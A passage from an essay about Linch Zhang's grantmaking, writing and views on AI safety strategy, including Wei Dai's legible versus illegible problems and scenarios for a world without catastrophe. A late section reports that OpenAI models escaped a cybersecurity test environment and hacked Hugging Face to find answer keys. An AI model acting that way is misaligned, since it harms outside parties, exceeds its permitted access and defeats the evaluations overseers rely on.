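EA Funds has nevertheless given the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, a full-time team led by Lowe Lundin. EA Funds hopes to repeat the success of its Animal Welfare Fund, which it attributes mainly to Karolina Sarek taking a full-time role there and hiring a strong team. The new fund will mostly make grants of less than $150,000 to projects that are just starting. It needs to make these grants quickly, because a founder who can't get money in time may take a safe job instead. Parikh, who is advising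 the new fund, accepts that dedicated staff help greatly with large numbers of small grants, and his doubts are strongest about spending billions well. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, is more enthusiastic about grantmaking as a profession. He estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work and wants more of them, partly because they can recruit founders and create projects as well as judge proposals.

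Zhang's published views fall between the two camps. In the chair advertisement, he wrote that part-time managers had many advantages but made the fund less reliable, and he wanted a full-time chair to lead them. In *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, Zhang (2024) counted some managers' own work in AI safety as a strength. He also argued that the fund should continue until robust replacements existed, which he doubted would happen soon. By 2026, according to Parikh, other funders were making many grants for technical research, policy work and career changes, so the gap that had kept Zhang at the fund was smaller.

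Neither side can cite a comparison of how the grants turned out. In 2023, Zhang admitted that a more competent group of funders would carefully evaluate its past grants, and that his own wasn't that competent. The Transformative AI Fund has promised quarterly reports on its grants and response times, with the first due before the end of 2026.

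## Research, public writing and when to stop, 2025 to 2026

Before the LTFF closed, Zhang had also turned to public writing and to research at Forethought. Forethought's page about him doesn't name a project. Writing suits him because he disliked managing people and had trouble keeping regular hours.

He often writes about a subject because he thinks nobody has explained it clearly. In late 2025 he published an introduction to stealth aircraft, which as far as he could tell was the best basic explanation online of a surprisingly simple idea. Before publishing his four-step case for AI catastrophe, he also asked readers of the EA Forum for the simplest arguments they knew, complaining that every one he had seen was overcomplicated.

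Zhang later listed the faults he had tried to avoid: stopping to explain how he differs from other people in the field, using jargon that outsiders can't follow, and sounding like science fiction when he no longer needs to (Linch, 2026). He didn't think he had fully succeeded, because he naturally adds extra details. When a reader criticised one of his introductions, he blamed his own lack of skill and invited the reader to write a better one.

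### Thirty posts in thirty days

In November 2025, Zhang attended Inkhaven, a residency in Oakland where 40 writers each published a post every day. In *Linch's top Inkhaven posts and reflections* (2025), he wrote that he had worried enough about quality to put his posts on a separate blog. He had hoped that a typical post would be solid and that three to five would combine original ideas with beautiful writing. Instead, his best posts were little better than solid, and none had both an original idea and what he considered competent execution. He was "profoundly disappointed" in himself, but felt better two weeks later, partly because people were still sharing the posts.

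A month like this tests a writer's fit, much as ELK did for alignment theorists. It also gave Zhang the quick feedback he likes, though some of it was misleading. Hardly anyone noticed his post on rock paper scissors when it came out, but it later became his most-liked post of the month. His most-read post, with almost 6,000 views, argued that middlemen, the people who help others coordinate, often matter more than the people who do the direct work. Grantmakers and research managers are middlemen in this sense, so the argument also applies to two of Zhang's former jobs.

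Only one of the ten posts he picked as his best was about AI safety. The topics of the others included board games, ageing and vaccine trials. Someone who writes to reduce AI risk would have to count those nine as practice, or as a way to attract readers who may later read about AI.

### Writing and research that AI may take over

By early 2026, Zhang had noticed that recent versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, could often find the conceptual mistake he had found in an article. He thought versions released before Claude Opus 4 essentially could not do this. He then corrected himself, saying that his examples had given Claude hints and that it usually missed the mistake without them.

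One reader concluded that people could now trust Claude with this task about as much as they would a reasonable colleague. Zhang wouldn't go that far. He quoted the startup adage "never outsource your core competency" and said that spotting certain kinds of conceptual error was, unfortunately, one of his. He still encouraged people who were worse at it, which he thought was most people, to try Claude.

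His 2026 comments on research into AI persuasion are an example of this skill. Researchers measure how much a conversation with an AI changes people's opinions, and others cite the results to predict how AI will affect politics. Zhang thinks many of them underestimate how hard it is to study realistic persuasion, for practical and ethical reasons. An experiment can overstate AI's influence because opinions are easier to change in a laboratory than during an election campaign. It can also understate that influence because a single session misses any effects that build up over months.

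Zhang also doubts that the experiments reveal much about future systems. In one, AIs beat expert human debaters by giving people large numbers of facts, and he finds it implausible that a truly superhuman persuader would work that way. AI companies have put less effort into persuasion than into coding, so he wouldn't be shocked if AI suddenly became much more persuasive. For software, researchers can plot the length of the tasks that AI can complete and extrapolate. Persuasion has no comparable graph, and he leans towards thinking that current methods couldn't reliably detect superhuman persuasion if AI achieved it.

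Zhang is gloomier about fiction. In an essay in *The Linchpin* on the science fiction writer Tomás Bjartur, he wrote that AI fiction was still considerably below the best human work in April, but that AI would inevitably overtake human writers within one to several years (Linch, 2026). Bjartur told Zhang that he had left a web development job to write, shortly before AI made that job obsolete. After about a year, Zhang considered him close to the top of the genre.

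If Zhang is right, anyone who hopes to influence the AI debate by writing has a reason to publish now rather than spend a decade learning the craft. Explaining an argument is different from writing a story, and readers may care who is making the argument. But Zhang has already watched AI improve at his own speciality, finding flaws in other people's reasoning.

### Which safety problems to work on

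The one Inkhaven post about AI safety was a reply to Wei Dai, who has written about neglected problems in the field for years. Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, published on 4 November 2025, divided AI safety problems by whether company leaders and policymakers can understand them. These decision-makers are unlikely to allow an AI to be deployed until the legible problems look solved. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so decision-makers may well allow deployment without a solution.

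Dai's examples of legible problems include an AI that helps terrorists build biological weapons or says it wants to wipe out humanity. Illegible problems are harder to illustrate because most readers won't recognise them as real. His follow-up, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, includes people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the possibility that extremely well-coordinated AIs will concentrate wealth and power.

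Dai concluded that working on legible problems may do no good, or even harm. With invented numbers, imagine that a company's AI has a legible problem that will take four years to solve and an illegible one that will take six. The company deploys in year four, when the illegible problem needs two more years of work. If extra researchers solve the legible problem a year sooner, the company deploys in year three, when the illegible problem needs three more years. If someone instead makes the illegible problem clear to the company's leaders by year two, they wait until year six to deploy. This is why Dai considers making a problem legible almost as good as solving it.

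The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's decision to work on alignment at Anthropic prompted the argument. Dai had long wanted more philosophers to work on AI safety, yet he felt inexplicably bad when he heard the news. He realised that he wanted philosophers to work on the problems that companies were overlooking. A commenter replied that Carlsmith could do this at Anthropic by making those problems legible to its employees.

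Zhang thought Dai was roughly right but had confused problems that leaders understand with problems that stop them from deploying. His counterexample was "AI psychosis", the delusions some people develop while talking to chatbots. Everyone in the industry can understand it, but companies keep deploying. He also suspected that leaders often fail to understand a problem because their income depends on not understanding it. In that case a clearer technical explanation won't help much, and it may be better to explain the problem to journalists, policymakers and the public, who have less reason to ignore it.

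Several commenters on Dai's post made similar objections. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Dai answered that his argument still holds if "legible" is replaced by "likely to stop deployment". The reply is sound, but it makes the argument much narrower. If the company in the invented example will deploy in year three whatever happens, the extra researchers don't bring the date forward, and because of their work the AI is deployed with one problem unsolved instead of two.

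Zhang's objection also weakens the case for Dai's remedy. If leaders ignore problems they already understand, helping them understand another one won't make them wait. Helping the public understand it works only if the public can put pressure on the company, for instance through regulation. This gives writers a useful role, but a less direct one than Dai had in mind.

Dai discussed another objection, which he attributed to Paul Christiano of ARC, that researchers may have to solve an easy, legible problem, such as training today's models to behave well, before they have the skills and knowledge for an obscure one. Dai doubted that the dependence was so strong, and asked whether even more obscure problems would be safer to work on. Another commenter worried that people usually overlook problems for good reason, so Dai's argument could draw scarce researchers away from urgent work. At least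 one reader came to care slightly less about how AI might help people build weapons of mass destruction, which the reader had been thinking about the month before.

The distinction also makes it harder to plan a career. Another comment noted that once a researcher has made a problem legible, continuing to work on it may start to do harm, so they ought to move on to another. Institutions and people rarely change direction that easily. Someone else replied that problems usually become legible gradually, and that work on a half-understood problem can help others understand it. That seems more realistic, and it gives researchers time to finish something before they move.

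### A climate essay that Zhang wouldn't write

In 2026, Zhang offered to advise or mentor anyone who would write a piece on the lessons of climate work for AI safety. He believed he had thought about climate change more than the vast majority of people in effective altruism, though less than its climate specialists. He still considered himself a poor fit to write the piece, because readers' trust might depend on who wrote it and he would miss cultural nuances. His ideal author was a climate scientist or policymaker who had moved, or was moving, into AI safety.

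The climate scientist's advantage in personal fit is a career that other climate people recognise, which Zhang can't acquire by reading. Zhang can still contribute his knowledge of the subject and his experience of commenting on drafts. He had taken a similar view of his Inkhaven post on vaccines, which proposed giving people new vaccines during a major pandemic without waiting for the final stage of trials. He thought the idea could save hundreds of thousands of lives, and hoped that somebody with more expertise would make a stronger case for it.

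People with roughly the right background exist. *Notes from the other existential risk* is by someone who has spent most of a career getting people and businesses to care about climate change, and who was surprised that the debates about AI took such a familiar form. *Messages, frames and messengers* is by a communications specialist who has worked mainly on climate and sustainability. The specialist took a course on AI strategy, then asked EA Forum readers to find flaws in a proposal whose guesses were written as predictions that people could check.

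### If the catastrophe doesn't come

In 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an outside company, because they had inferred that the answers might be stored there. Zhang compared them to a student who breaks into the house of a professor's friend to steal the answer key. He suspected that other serious incidents had not yet been made public.

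That year he also discussed what he would do if AI became much more capable and the world stayed mostly normal. He found such a future hard to imagine, and thought that if he was wrong about the danger, it would more likely be because AI had stopped improving. But he described four ways things could go.

Zhang thought that if AI became much more capable and the world remained normal, the most likely explanation would be strong global governance. Governments would have slowed development or controlled the risks of existing models, and probably both. The amount of safety work left would depend on how well this governance worked, and Zhang would stay only if it could benefit from his help.

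Zhang thought it possible, though less likely, that alignment would instead turn out to be easy, and that AIs far cleverer than people would do what people intended. The field would then have little of its central problem left to solve. He said that his next job would certainly not be up to his "2026-self", and that he should ask the AIs what to do, if his efforts still mattered at all.

Progress might also have stalled slightly above the 2026 level, with AI having mastered a few more fields, as it had mathematics and cybersecurity, without becoming generally dangerous. Zhang would want to see several years of minimal progress, convincing evidence that AI couldn't automate AI research, and signs that robotics, persuasion and long-term autonomy had stalled too. He thought some people should then continue working on safety, perhaps returning to theory if current methods clearly would never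 produce human-level AI. He would probably work on something else, though he wasn't sure.

In the most worrying future, AI is extraordinarily capable and still improving, nobody has solved alignment or governance, and no disaster has happened yet. Zhang thought it would then be reasonable to believe that catastrophe was imminent and that people, including him, should still be working very hard to prevent it.

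He also considered a mixed scenario, in which further incidents like the Hugging Face hack end the push for general AI while specialised systems, such as self-driving cars and biology models, keep improving. He expected less money for AI safety in that scenario than under strong governance or a simple stall, but probably more than in 2025 and 2026. People who stayed in the field could therefore still expect to find funding.

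### What would change his mind

Zhang set a limit on his advice for the most worrying future. If AIs were superhuman at science, long-term planning and real-world robotics (or had another route to power, such as persuasion or nanotechnology) for three to five years without a major catastrophe, he would probably be wrong for some key reason, most obviously strong governance or easy alignment. Without this limit, the advice could justify AI safety work forever, because as long as AI keeps improving and the problems remain unsolved, someone can say every year that catastrophe is just around the corner.

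A few years without a catastrophe should change someone's mind more if they expected one soon. Suppose, for illustration, that Zhang gives even odds to two views of superhuman AI, one predicting a 30% chance of catastrophe each year and the other 1%. After four years without a catastrophe, he should put only 20% on the more dangerous view. But if that view had predicted a 5% chance each year, he should still give it 46%. A 5% yearly risk adds up to 64% over two decades, which is plenty of reason to keep working. Zhang's limit therefore makes sense for someone who expects catastrophe soon after AI passes these thresholds, but would be too short for someone who expects a lower yearly risk that adds up over decades.

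Zhang already thought in 2026 that AI had mastered mathematics and cybersecurity, but that wasn't enough to start the count. If AI spends ten years just short of superhuman planning or robotics, those years don't count against him. They don't count as a stall either, because AI is still improving. Progress in robotics is fairly easy to observe, since a robot either does the job or doesn't, but progress in persuasion is much harder to observe. Zhang would want to see persuasion stall before he moved on, yet he doubts that current studies could detect superhuman persuasion even after it had arrived.

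A quiet period also wouldn't show whether safety work had been a mistake. If alignment was easy all along, much of the work was probably unnecessary. If governments kept AI under control, that may be partly because people like Zhang spent years on the problem, and the controls might fail if everyone left.
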